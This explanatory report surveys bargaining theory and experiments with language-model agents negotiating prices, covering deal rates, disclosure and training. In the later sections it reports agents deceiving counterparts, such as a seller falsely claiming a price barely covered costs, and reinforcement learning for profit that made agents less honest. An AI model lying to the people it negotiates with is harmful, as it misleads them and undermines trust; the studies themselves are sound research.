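When agents answer in ten seconds, waiting for one more reply loses almost nothing. If a block of computing time loses 10 percent of its worth an hour, a ten-second delay on a gain of 40 dollars costs about one cent. With a discount factor of 0.9 per round, the same delay would cost 4 dollars. Liang and Xu therefore treat their discounted figures as a stress test, and the loss of 21 to 34 percent does not predict what agents that finish in a minute would lose. When they removed discounting from the prompts, talks grew from 3.39 to 4.02 rounds, and efficiency, measured before subtracting losses from delay, stayed the same.

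Delay matters when a round takes longer than the agents themselves need. If an employee has to approve every counteroffer, three rounds can take three days. Meanwhile, the other side may find another partner, or the software may fail. Liang and Xu suggest that a discount factor could represent the chance that talks break down after each round, but they did not test this. *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* adds that some goods are perishable, as tonight's computing time is.

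Fast messages also do little to shorten a contest over who can wait longer. In Cramton's equilibrium, a delay convinces the other side only because the agent that delays loses by waiting. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the seller with a cost of 10 would have to stay silent for three years instead of three hours. Letting the agents make an offer every minute instead of every day changes their expected gains by less than 0.1 percent.

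Fast rounds, on the other hand, badly hurt a seller that faces the Coase problem. With ten-second rounds and a loss of 10 percent an hour, the formula that gave an opening ask of $24.03 gives one of about $1.64. Language models may not reason far enough ahead for this to happen, but a seller's principal should not rely on that.

### Setting the limits

If the agents only have to settle a price, one round is a sensible starting point, and more should be added only if a trial shows that they help. Extra rounds are more likely to help when the agents must also work out what to trade, as the strongest models did with quantities. Liang and Xu recommend a cap on rounds, a rule for referring stalled talks to a person, and a final-offer procedure for urgent contracts.

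A cap is too loose if the agents make nearly all their concessions in the last round or two no matter where it is set, and too tight if talks often fail while the two offers are still approaching each other. The operator also has to enforce the cap, because if it keeps granting extensions, the seller in the two-offer case is back in the unlimited case. Falling opening asks are a sign that buyers have noticed the extensions.

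Who should propose depends on which side has private information. If only one side does, letting that side make a single offer avoids the loss, since it knows what the other will accept. For example, a buyer who knows the seller's cost is 0 offers next to nothing, and they always trade. *Only Time Will Tell (2020)* states that the Coase outcome follows if the uninformed side makes all the offers and trade is always clearly worthwhile, but that alternating offers can bring delay back.

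A proposer with too much power may drive the other side away. Two warning signs are a falling number of participants on one side and a split that shifts sharply when the agents swap roles in a trial. Going first made little difference for Liang and Xu's models, whose buyers got 54.1 percent when they opened and 52.8 percent when they did not. If the number of offers is capped, it matters who makes the last offer, because the other agent can only take it or leave it. With ten alternating offers, the agent that went second makes the last one.

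The penalty for continuing can be a flat fee or a loss in proportion to the gain. A flat fee falls hardest on small trades, and Cramton notes that when it is the only penalty for waiting, agents can no longer use delay to show who has more to gain, so bargaining ends after a single offer. To impose a proportional penalty, a designer can have the platform end the talks with a fixed probability after each round, which works like a discount factor however fast the agents respond. Either penalty is too low if agents repeat the same demands for many rounds, and too high if trades with small gains disappear or agents accept first offers that a single counteroffer would have improved. It has no effect if the principal bears it and the agent's instructions never mention it.

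## Test whether the agents close the right deals

The share of talks that end in a deal is usually the first result of a trial, but it is a poor guide. Two pairs of agents can each trade the block of computing time in 28 percent of encounters and still gain different amounts. A pair that follows the second-best rule gains 14.06 dollars per encounter, while a pair that trades in a random 56 percent of the worthwhile cases gains 9.38 dollars. A third pair might reach the same 28 percent partly through deals that lose money. A tester can tell these pairs apart only by knowing both principals' figures in every encounter.

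### What a test must contain

A result bears on the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem only if both agents have private limits and the tester knows the probability distributions those limits are drawn from. Liang and Xu's supply contracts don't qualify because only the buyer has private information. Limits that real people supply are hard to use. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), where agents traded employees' belongings, an AI interviewer asked the participants for their prices beforehand, but nobody could check whether someone who wanted at least 40 dollars for a bicycle would have refused 30.

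The test also needs negotiations in which no price suits both sides. Without them, an agent that accepts every offer looks like an excellent negotiator. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had language models negotiate the sale of a car but designed no such cases, so their results can't show whether the agents would have walked away from one. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, gave the buyer's agent a budget below the seller's cost in one fifth of their negotiations.

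Zhu and colleagues let the agents talk freely and used another language model to read each round, extract the latest price and decide whether the buyer had accepted it. If that model misreads a sentence, its mistake looks like a mistake by the agents. Giving the agents separate fields for binding offers and for talk avoids this problem but may change how they bargain. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports better outcomes under structured protocols than in free chat. A firm whose agents will negotiate in free chat should therefore test them that way as well.

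Finally, the tester needs a computed benchmark that fits the figures in the test. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) found that two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra traded in about 92 percent of cases. They compared this with a theoretical upper bound of about 74 percent, though they noted that no existing theoretical model matched their setting exactly. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the 74 percent is a share of the possible gains, not of the deals, and comes from an especially unfavourable pair of distributions. For the block of computing time, strategic agents can reach 84 percent of the gains, and where the ranges barely overlap they can reach almost all of them.

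*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of benchmark. The agent negotiates against a program with known rules, and the paper computes the best strategy against that program. This measures how much the agent earns for its own principal, whereas the theorem is about how much the two sides gain together.

| Experiment | Private limits on both sides | Cases with no worthwhile deal | Binding offers separate from talk | Computed benchmark |
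|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergemann and colleagues | Yes | One third | Yes | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes, but one side is a fixed program | One third | Yes | Best strategy against that program |
| Deng and colleagues | Yes | Some | Offers only, no free talk | Only when both figures are known |
| Zhu and colleagues | Yes | One fifth | No | No |
| Cosentino and colleagues | Yes | None by design | Yes | Best contracts under full information |
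| Liang and Xu | Buyer only | None | Yes | Equilibrium |
| Anthropic | Stated, not verified | Unknown | No | No |

None of these experiments compares its agents with the second best, so none directly tests the limit that the theorem sets.

The number of negotiations also matters. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, estimated from preliminary data that 100 to 200 negotiations per agent were usually enough to pick the same winner at least 95 percent of the time. Estimating the average gain to within a few cents takes many more. Reusing the same costs and values for every pair of agents helps, because differences between pairs then can't come from some pairs being given easier costs and values.

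### Five models, 600 items

Bergemann and colleagues come closest to a complete test, and their design provides enough information to calculate the missing benchmark. They had five models from 2025 negotiate the prices of 600 second-hand and retail goods. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. For 200 of the goods, the seller's cost exceeded the buyer's value. The seller's agent posted a price, the buyer's agent replied, and the two had up to ten rounds. The agents' prompts included negotiating advice and an instruction to compare every price with their limit before acting.

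The table gives each model's average against all five opponents. All columns except the last refer to the 400 goods for which a worthwhile deal existed.

| Model | Deals closed as buyer | Deals closed as seller | Share of gain as buyer | Share of gain as seller | Seller's opening price ÷ cost | Sales at a loss when no good deal existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.0% | 95.6% | 47.2% | 77.0% | 3.04 | 0% |
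| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 96.7% | 91.7% | 44.9% | 72.6% | 2.06 | 0.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.0% | 95.2% | 34.1% | 57.7% | 2.07 | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94.4% | 92.1% | 35.1% | 49.6% | 1.97 | 0.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86.4% | 94.9% | 24.3% | 57.6% | 2.14 | 1.9% |

OpenAI's o3 took the largest share of the gain in both roles and still closed the most deals. As a seller, it opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then gave up 55 percent of its remaining margin per round, more than any other seller. As a buyer, it conceded the most slowly, at 47 percent per round.

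High opening demands worked in this tournament, but the evidence for slow concession is mixed. Gemini-2.5-Flash conceded 67 percent per round as a buyer and got the smallest share and the fewest deals. Among sellers, Gemini-2.5-Pro conceded the most slowly and got nearly as large a share as o3, but it closed the fewest deals. Five models are also too few to separate the effect of a tactic from other differences between the models. High demands may also work only while they are unusual, because if every seller asked for three times its cost, a buyer's agent could divide the asking price by three to estimate the cost.

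Loss-making deals were rare on average. When a worthwhile deal existed, every model accepted a loss in less than 1 percent of cases. When none existed, buyers did so in at most 0.4 percent of cases and sellers in at most 2.3 percent. Some models accepted losses more often against a forceful opponent. With o3 as the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5 percent of the cases without a worthwhile deal, and Gemini-2.5-Flash in 9.5 percent. When o3 played both sides, the seller never accepted a loss. A principal who tests an agent only against average opponents will therefore underestimate its losses against forceful ones.

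How many of the worthwhile deals could strategic agents have closed? Bergemann and colleagues drew each seller's cost uniformly at random from 60 to 90 percent of the item's lowest past price, and each buyer's value from 40 percent of that price to a little above the highest past price, also uniformly. For a hair dryer in their catalogue that had sold for between 365 and 430 dollars, the seller's cost could be anything from 219 to 329 dollars and the buyer's value anything from 146 to 436.

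The budget calculation from the computing-time example also applies here. Deals over the hair dryer must yield 108.57 dollars on average, but the worthwhile ones average only 84. The second-best rule therefore trades only when the gain is at least 46 dollars. It closes 72 percent of the worthwhile deals and collects 92 percent of the possible gain. No voluntary, self-financing procedure can close a larger share if the agents know the odds and bargain for profit. For the second-hand goods from Craigslist, which make up 60 percent of the catalogue, the limits are 89 percent of the worthwhile deals and 99 percent of the possible gain.

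Two o3 agents closed 99.3 percent of their worthwhile deals. They could look up past prices, but could not work out the odds from those alone. Agents outside equilibrium can exceed the ceiling, as two naively honest agents do under the halfway rule. Such high rates may not last once principals start tuning their agents for profit.

### Training an agent to hold out, or to close

The same study shows what tuning can do. Bergemann and colleagues trained two small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family in two stages. First the models learned to imitate negotiations that a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, had conducted with itself. Then they practised against GPT-4.1 and received a reward after each negotiation, a method known as reinforcement learning. The larger of the two models, with 14 billion parameters, produced these results as a seller against GPT-4.1:

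| Stage | Worthwhile deals closed | Share of the gain per deal | Share over all worthwhile cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 97.3% | 39.4% | 38.3% |
| After imitation | 49.3% | 58.0% | 28.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 99.0% | 40.2% | 39.8% |

Imitation taught the model to hold out for better terms. This raised its share per deal by half but lost so many deals that its principal earned less overall. Profit per completed deal can therefore mislead a tester as badly as the deal rate. In the other three combinations of model size and role, imitation raised overall earnings against GPT-4.1. For example, the smaller model, as seller, went from 26.0 to 42.5 percent of the available gain.

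Reinforcement learning undid most of this because of how it rewarded deals. One part of the reward was the agent's share of the gain from a profitable deal, and it was zero if the agent walked away or made a deal at a loss. The agent could score on this part only by agreeing, so it had no reason to prefer walking away to accepting a bad price. Before training, the smaller model sold at a loss in 4 percent of the cases without a good deal. Imitation reduced this to 0.5 percent, and reinforcement learning brought it back to 4 percent. Against o3-mini, which it had not faced in training, the rate reached 6.5 percent. Bergemann and colleagues suggest an explicit penalty for loss-making deals and a wider range of training opponents.

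This was a pilot with two small models, but the same mistake is easy to make elsewhere. For example, a firm that pays its software supplier for each completed deal gives the supplier the same incentive.

### What agents do with what they know

Newer models rarely fail to reach a deal, but their earnings differ widely. Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models in 1,800 negotiations each against their fixed program. All but GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model, closed at least 95 percent of the worthwhile deals. Those twelve captured 52 to 69 percent of the gain. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had the highest deal rate, 99.9 percent, but the lowest earnings of the twelve. Claude Opus 4.6 closed 99.3 percent and earned the most, though only 76 percent of what the best strategy would have earned. Its successor, Opus 4.7, did slightly worse.

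GPT-4o-mini closed 52 percent of the worthwhile deals and captured 19 percent of the gain. A rule of a few lines of code, which gave up 30 percent of the remaining margin with each offer, captured 39 percent. Anyone about to deploy a language model to negotiate should test a rule like this alongside it.

The program's style varied, and in some styles its messages accurately reflected whether it was conciliatory or aggressive. Every model earned 1 to 6 percentage points less of the gain when the messages were informative, even though the information should have helped. Zhang and colleagues found that the agents conceded more than necessary when the tone was warm, and that their play became brittle under pressure. They also gave some agents the exact probabilities of the program's hidden traits that an ideal observer would have inferred from the offers so far. For Claude Opus 4.7, this closed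 only 1 percent of the gap to the best strategy.

Cosentino and colleagues also found that agents didn't make full use of what they knew. Their agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, such as price, colour, delivery and warranty, and each weighted the terms privately. An agent that knows the other side's priorities should be able to concede terms it cares little about in return for terms it values. To test this, the researchers told the buyer, the seller, both or neither what mattered most to the other side, and ran 100 trials of each condition with Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. They scored each agent's outcome from 0, its walk-away point, to 1, its ideal contract.

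When only the seller knew the other side's priorities, its average score fell from 0.446 to 0.402, while the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719. The seller's loss could be due to chance, but the results show no benefit from the extra information. Talks also failed in 22 percent of trials, up from 13 percent. The models had understood the information, since their written reasoning usually named the other side's priorities correctly, but sellers gave buyers what they wanted and asked for little in return. In the sedan trials, the final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

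Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to write down, before every offer, what they would concede and what they wanted in return. Individual offers looked more sensible, but the contracts were no more efficient. Among agents that knew each other's priorities, the share of talks that failed rose from 13 to 20 percent. This experiment and the one with the fixed program suggest that more information or a tidier format will not by itself make agents bargain better. The car sale experiment used only one main model, with a check against DeepSeek-R1, and newer models may plan further ahead.

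### When one side has the better agent

*Project Deal* tested agents of unequal strength in a market for real goods. Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees, gave each a budget of 100 dollars, and had its model Claude interview them about what they would sell, what they wanted and at what prices. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals in the company's Slack workspace without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Participants exchanged goods only for the deals made in one of the all-Opus versions, which produced 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars.

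The four versions produced 782 deals, enough to compare prices for the same item. An Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

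The participants with the weaker agent did not seem to notice their disadvantage. They saw the results of all four versions but didn't know how the versions differed. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, and 11 of them preferred Haiku's results. A moderate preference for Opus could easily go undetected in a group this small, but participants evidently found it hard to see a disadvantage that shows up in the prices.

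The experiment can't show whether the agents closed the right deals. The agents listed more than 500 items, but nobody knows how many of these a colleague valued more than the owner did, so the 186 deals could be nearly all of the worthwhile ones or only a small share. The stated prices may also already include some bargaining, since people who told their agents to negotiate hard had named asking prices about 26 dollars higher than the others. A better price for one side comes at the other's expense. If Opus gets 27 dollars more for the bicycle, the buyer pays 27 dollars more. Only the extra deals could have added to the total gain.

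Zhu and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered more for sellers than for buyers. Nine models bargained over real products such as phones, cars and houses, with public retail prices. When GPT-3.5, the weakest model, was the seller, the average discount varied by 2.6 percentage points across buyer models. When it was the buyer, the average discount varied by 14.9 points across seller models. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) estimates that a weaker agent costs buyers around 2 percent of the price and sellers up to 14 percent of their profit. In *Project Deal*, by contrast, the model mattered about equally for buyers and sellers.

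It is unclear whether a principal with a weaker model could make up for it with better instructions. In *Project Deal*, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on whether it sold an item or on the price, once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices. Vaccaro and colleagues' competition suggests that instructions can matter when everyone has the same model. They invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write prompts for GPT-4o-mini. The resulting agents all negotiated with one another over a chair, a lease and a job, more than 120,000 times in total.

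Agents with warmer prompts reached more deals. In the lease and job negotiations, which involved several issues, they also earned more points overall, despite earning fewer per completed deal. Agents with more dominant prompts claimed more of the value when they reached a deal. But these agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, which missed nearly half of the worthwhile deals against Zhang and colleagues' program. A warm prompt may have corrected a weakness that stronger models don't have, so its benefit may not carry over to them.

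### How failures look in a log

A tester who stores both principals' limits alongside the offers can recognise five failures.

- Accepting a loss. The final price is above the buyer's value or below the seller's cost. The agent's reasoning may show why. In early versions of Deng and colleagues' experiment, agents sometimes treated their minimum price as a target, and this nearly stopped once the prompt repeated that the minimum was absolute.
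- Missing a good deal. The talks end without agreement although the value exceeds the cost. The clearest sign of an error is an agent that refuses a price better than its limit when no further offer can follow. Earlier refusals may be sound strategy.
- Deadlock. Both agents repeat their offers, or move by a few cents, until they run out of rounds. Zhu and colleagues stopped the talks after 30 rounds and counted them as refusals, so a tester who looks only at outcomes would confuse deadlocks with deliberate exits.
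- Exceeding the budget. The price is higher than the principal allowed, even if the good might be worth it. Stanford HAI describes a buyer who hoped to spend 500 dollars on an iPhone with a usual price of 1,000. The agent bought it for 900.
- Yielding to pressure. The agent improves its offer after a message that contains no new price, or makes two concessions in a row. To measure the effect, the tester can run the same case against a mild opponent and a forceful one.

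Checking every price against the principal's limits before the agent can accept it prevents the first and fourth failures, but only if the limits are right. Zhu and colleagues found that buyers' agents with large budgets settled sooner and got smaller discounts on the same products. They count this as a failure, but in the equilibrium for sealed bids, a buyer who values the good more also offers more. The mistake may lie in the instructions, if the agent treats the budget as the value of the good. A principal should state both the budget and the value, because a phone may be worth 600 dollars to someone who has 1,500 to spend.

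### What better models can and cannot fix

Better models have largely stopped accepting losses. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, each of the 13 models faced 600 cases without a worthwhile deal. The program never went beyond its own limit, so any agreement would have meant a loss for the model. Twelve models never agreed, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus agreed once. A few models still broke a rule, for example by proposing a price beyond their own limit, but in no more than about 2 percent of negotiations. The program did not argue as forcefully as a strong model might, so the models may not avoid losses as reliably against one.

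Missed deals are harder to interpret because they can come from strategy as well as poor bargaining. If two agents used to close 95 percent of their worthwhile deals over the hair dryer and new versions close only 70 percent, the deal rate may just have fallen to what the theorem allows.

One way to find out is to repeat the same encounters with both figures visible to both agents. Suppose the agents that bargain over computing time gain 12 dollars per encounter with private figures and 16 dollars with visible ones. With private figures, they fall 4.67 dollars short of the first best. About 67 cents of this comes from bargaining errors, since the agents lose that much even when both figures are visible. Another 2.60 dollars is the loss that strategic agents can't avoid when the figures are private. Better prompts or a different procedure might recover the remaining 1.40 dollars.

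## Decide what the agents should reveal and whether to believe them

A tester can show each agent the other's figure, but few principals would allow this in a live negotiation. A seller's agent that reveals a cost of 30 dollars invites an offer of 31. Agents still talk about their limits, sometimes truthfully, and a marketplace operator can decide what to tell them about each other.

### Would honest agents escape the limit?

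Suppose two honest agents bargain over the block of computing time under the halfway rule. The seller's principal then switches to the most profitable agent it can find, and the buyer's principal later does the same.

| Agents | Seller's profit | Buyer's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | $8.33 | $8.33 | $16.67 |
| Seller's agent shades, buyer's is honest | $11.11 | $3.70 | $14.81 |
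| Buyer's agent adjusts to the shading seller | $7.41 | $4.94 | $12.35 |
| Straight-line equilibrium | $7.03 | $7.03 | $14.06 |

The seller's principal earns a third more by switching, while the buyer's profit falls by more than half. The total stays above the second best until the buyer's principal responds, then drops to 12.35 dollars. If both principals keep adjusting, they approach the straight-line equilibrium. The two principals earn more together when both agents are honest, but either one can earn more by abandoning honesty, and with a language model the switch may require only a new prompt.

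A developer could make honesty harder to remove by training it into the model. This might stop false statements, but a seller's agent can ask for 45 when the seller's cost is 30 without lying. To beat the second best, agents would have to bid or volunteer their true limits at their principals' expense.

*Bilateral trading with naive traders* (Saran, 2011) studies markets where some traders always report truthfully. A designer can take these traders' gains and use them to subsidise trades between strategic traders. In the running example, full efficiency requires rents of twice the gains from trade. If half of the agents on each side are honest and the rules leave them nothing, the rents halve and the budget balances. Saran shows that the best mechanism must take all of the honest traders' gains, so their principals would have good reason to replace them. Crawford similarly finds that when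 traders think only a few steps ahead, the best mechanism exploits their predictably wrong beliefs.

If the rules are fixed, honest traders can help or hurt, because they make more trades themselves but also tempt strategic traders to shade their offers more. *(In)efficiency in private value bargaining with naive players* (Possajennikov and Saran, 2023) gives a case where the seller's cost is $10 or $70 and the buyer's value is $30 or $90. When everyone is strategic, the halfway rule has a fully efficient equilibrium. A seller with a cost of $10 and a buyer with a value of $30 both name $30, while a seller with a cost of $70 and a buyer with a value of $90 both name $70.

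Now suppose a few sellers honestly ask for 10. A buyer with a value of 30 does better to bid 10 than 30, because it then pays an honest seller 10 dollars instead of 20. It loses its trades with strategic sellers. Those trades earned the buyer nothing, but each one would have given the seller a gain of 20 dollars.

Possajennikov and Saran tested this by sometimes matching people with computers that always bid their true figure. The participants knew about the computers but not when they faced one. They shaded their bids about as much as before, and efficiency did not fall. Where it rose, the whole increase came from the computers' truthful bids.

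### People who talk before they bid

*The Sealed Bid Mechanism* (Radner and Schotter, 1989) reports eight experiments in which people traded using sealed bids. They captured a large part of the gains from trade, and their bids roughly followed the straight-line equilibrium. But they may not have worked out that equilibrium. According to *Inefficiency in Private Value Bargaining with Naive Players* (Possajennikov and Saran, 2018), the same average bids result if a quarter of the traders think one step ahead and three quarters think two.

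People can do better than the theoretical limit if they talk first. *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* (Valley, Thompson and colleagues, 2002) found this especially when people met face to face. Pairs often agreed on a single price that reflected both their private values, and then both bid it. In *Dyadic Processes of Disclosure and Reciprocity in Bargaining with Communication* (McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman, 2003), people who could talk or write to each other captured 98 percent of the possible gains. McGinn and colleagues attribute this to reciprocal disclosure, in which one side reveals its private value and the other responds in kind.

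Typed chat between strangers may work less well. *An Experiment on Partnership Protocols for Bilateral Trade with Incomplete Information* (Sopher and Sopher, 2012) used exactly the running example, where the limit is 84 percent of the gains. Participants captured 73 percent without talking, 81 percent if they chatted before learning their figures, and only 70 percent if they chatted afterwards.

The later chats conveyed some information. Sellers asked about 14 cents more for each extra dollar of the buyer's value, and buyers bid about 9 cents more for each extra dollar of the seller's cost. But when a trade was worthwhile, the average ask was higher with talk than without ($60.60 versus $53), and the average bid was lower ($43.40 versus $48.60). The results are preliminary, with one session of at most 20 people per condition, so the difference between 73 and 70 percent may mean little.

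None of these results refutes the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, because it covers only agents in equilibrium. A buyer who reveals a value of 90 and then bids the agreed price could often have earned more by claiming 70. People seem to accept the lower earnings, perhaps because they dislike lying to someone's face. But *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* reports that people also keep shading their bids even where honesty is strictly the best strategy.

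A few honest traders may be enough to make the others misreport less. *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining* (Saran, 2009) adds a small share of traders who always tell the truth and say they are keen to trade. Strategic traders use communication to signal a tougher position, and the honest ones give way. A strategic trader can therefore get a favourable deal if it meets an honest one, but would lose that deal by misreporting too much. It misreports less as a result, and even a tiny share of honest traders raises the equilibrium's efficiency above the usual limit. *How Naiveté improves efficiency in trading with preplay communication* (Saran, 2012) reaches the same conclusion.

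But talking does not guarantee an efficient agreement. In their 2018 experiment, Possajennikov and Saran also let people meet face to face in a case where full efficiency was possible in theory. Efficiency rose but fell short of the maximum, because some people still misreported their figures and the talks then sometimes stalled.

Language models learn from human text, so they may pick up human habits of disclosure and keep them for as long as their principals tolerate the disadvantages.

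### Language models that know too much

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested what language models do with private information. Two copies of the same model bargained over cheap goods such as rice, salt and bread. In each of up to six rounds, both sent a message and a price at the same time, and they traded at the midpoint once the bid reached the ask. There were four conditions: both agents knew both price limits, only the seller did, only the buyer did, or each knew only its own. Each of five models played 80 negotiations in each condition.

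Another model, GPT-5.2, read the transcripts and the true limits and scored the agents' honesty and credulity from 0 to 4. For honesty, 0 means an outright lie, 1 means misleading claims, and 2 means withholding information without misleading. For credulity, 2 means the agent evaluates claims critically, and 3 means it tends to trust them.

| Model | Buyer's share of the gain if only the seller knows both limits | Seller's share if only the buyer knows both limits | Honesty of the informed seller and buyer | Credulity of the uninformed buyer and seller |
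|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% | 1.09, 1.02 | 2.58, 2.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% | 1.04, 1.01 | 2.28, 2.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% | 1.20, 1.16 | 2.25, 2.35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% | 1.13, 1.26 | 2.31, 2.51 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% | 1.25, 1.23 | 2.48, 2.69 |

The less informed side got more of the gain with every model and in both roles, the opposite of what standard theory predicts. The informed agents misled their opponents, who were fairly trusting, but did not get a better price by doing so.

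The uninformed agents' advantage came mostly from their opening offers. For rice, the seller's limit could be between $1.20 and $2.10. A buyer that knew only this range typically opened about a fifth of the way up, at around $1.38, which was often below the seller's true limit. Across the goods, about two thirds of uninformed agents opened beyond the other side's limit, compared with 5 to 7 percent when both limits were known. Uninformed agents also made larger concessions later, but their opening offers were so extreme that they still finished ahead. Informed agents made slightly less demanding opening offers than they did when both sides knew both limits, and they conceded more. Without messages, GPT-5.2's uninformed buyers lost about half of their advantage, while its uninformed sellers kept nearly all of theirs.

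These results don't give a principal enough reason to rely on ignorance as a bargaining tactic. Each model played only against itself, and the effect did not appear in a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. The tactic would also fail against an opponent that refused to concede.

In individual cases, a false claim did benefit the agent that made it. A Claude Opus 4.7 seller with a cost of $1.32 for a loaf of bread told a buyer that $1.50 barely covered the flour and time. It later said it could not go below $2.30, and sold at that price to a buyer that valued the loaf at $2.64.

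The honesty scores are better for comparing conditions than for measuring how often agents lie. A second judge, GLM 5.2, ranked the experiments in almost the same order as the first judge, GPT-5.2, but reported more lying. When the negotiators were the two Claude models and GPT-5.2, GLM 5.2 found outright lies in 10 to 25 percent of its ratings, while GPT-5.2 found them in 4 to 7 percent. In a check of 20 negotiations, one of the researchers gave exactly the same score as GPT-5.2 only 27 percent of the time.

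The experiment also provides little evidence about the theorem, because the ranges for the buyer's and seller's limits never overlap. The buyer's limit for rice ran from $2.10 to $3.00, so a posted price of $2.10 would have suited every pair. The untrained agents closed at least 97.5 percent of their deals, slightly fewer than they would have at that fixed price.

### Training for profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The reward was the agent's share of the gain, or zero if there was no deal, with no added reward for deception.

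Training the buyer moved the price by 45 percent of the available gain in the buyer's favour, and the buyer's honesty score fell by about 0.35. Training the seller moved the price by 35 or 47 percent in the seller's favour, depending on the training method, and the seller's honesty score fell by 0.44 or 0.72. With the more aggressive method, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on average. This seller's deal rate was also 28 percentage points lower.

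The trained agents did not learn to lie eloquently. In one example, a jointly trained seller still wrote that it wanted a fair price for both parties, but asked $7 for a bag of salt worth $6.17 to the buyer. Yet removing the friendly messages in one condition cut the more aggressive seller's deal rate from 63 percent to 2.5 percent.

When one model learned both roles by playing against itself, the outcome was worse for the pair. When only the buyer knew both limits, two untrained copies captured 90 percent of the gains and two trained copies captured 83 percent. A posted price would have captured all of the gains. A firm that tunes its agent for profit should therefore check the agent's messages for false claims afterwards, even if nobody asked it to deceive.

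### Finding value and capturing it

Agents can use information to find a better deal or to take a larger share of the gain. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) separates these uses in an experiment with ten recent models. The experimenters, not the agents, decided what each side learned, and they disclosed only true information.

| Setting | Coarse disclosure | Full disclosure |
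|---|---|---|
| Two agents exchange units of two resources | Which resource the other side values more | Its exact values |
| A buyer and a seller bargain over one good | Whether a profitable price exists | Both exact limits |
| Three buyers and three sellers each submit one sealed price | The order of values and of costs | All exact values and costs |

A third level told agents only their own figures. In most of the experiment, each model played against copies of itself.

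An example from the trading game shows the conflict. Agent A has plenty of resource X and agent B has plenty of Y. Suppose each values the resource it lacks at 70 dollars a unit and the one it has at 30. If they swap two units for two, each gains 80 dollars. If A knows B's exact values, it can see that B would also accept one X for two Y. A would then gain 110 dollars and B would gain 10, so A does better than in the even swap, but their combined gain falls from 160 dollars to 120. If A knows only which resource B values more, it can still find the even swap, but it can't tell how uneven a swap B would accept.

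In one market, two copies of Claude Sonnet 5 behaved this way. They swapped one unit for one when they had no information, two for two when they had rankings, and one for two when they had exact values. On average, though, exact values helped this model. The next table gives realised gains as a percentage of the maximum.

| Setting and model | Coarse | Full |
|---|---|---|
| Trade, Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
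| Trade, GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Trade, GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Trade, GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Auction, Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction, Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Auction, GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Auction, Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

In the trading game, exact values helped only the models in the table that missed good swaps without them. GPT-6 Sol already found nearly all the good swaps from rankings, and it used the extra detail to demand more. In the markets where agent B had more room to do this, B's gain as a share of the maximum rose by 11.1 percentage points and A's fell by 22.5.

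With more resources, good exchanges become harder to find and detailed disclosure becomes more useful. When agents had ten resources, disclosing exact values raised the realised gains of nine models and left GPT-6 Sol's nearly unchanged. Full disclosure lowered GPT-5.1's gains with two resources but raised them from 63.8 to 80.4 percent with ten. Conversation can partly replace disclosure. When GPT-5.1's agents knew only their own values, extending their talks from two messages to twelve raised their gains by 30.6 points.

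Full disclosure lowered total gains in the auctions for nine of the ten models. The rules still paired the right buyers with the right sellers, but the buyers' offers fell short of the sellers' asking prices. For example, a seller with a cost of 20 who knows that a buyer would pay 80 may ask for 70, while the buyer, who knows the seller's cost, offers 30. They could trade at any price between 20 and 80 if both named it, but they have one try and cannot talk. The losses were largest where the gap between the seller's cost and what the buyer would pay was wide.

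Erdogan and colleagues score each bargaining negotiation by how evenly it divides the gain, from 1 for an equal split to 0 for no deal. With six messages, moving from coarse to full disclosure lowered Grok 4.7's score from 0.71 to 0.17 but raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 80 to 100 percent. Since the price only divides the gain, full disclosure made the outcomes more efficient but much less equal. The same change raised GPT-6 Sol's score from 0.71 to 0.83.

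Under full disclosure, the side that made the first offer took most of the gain in short talks. With one offer and one reply, GPT-5.1 sellers got 97.3 percent of the gain when they made the offer and 0.4 percent when they received it.

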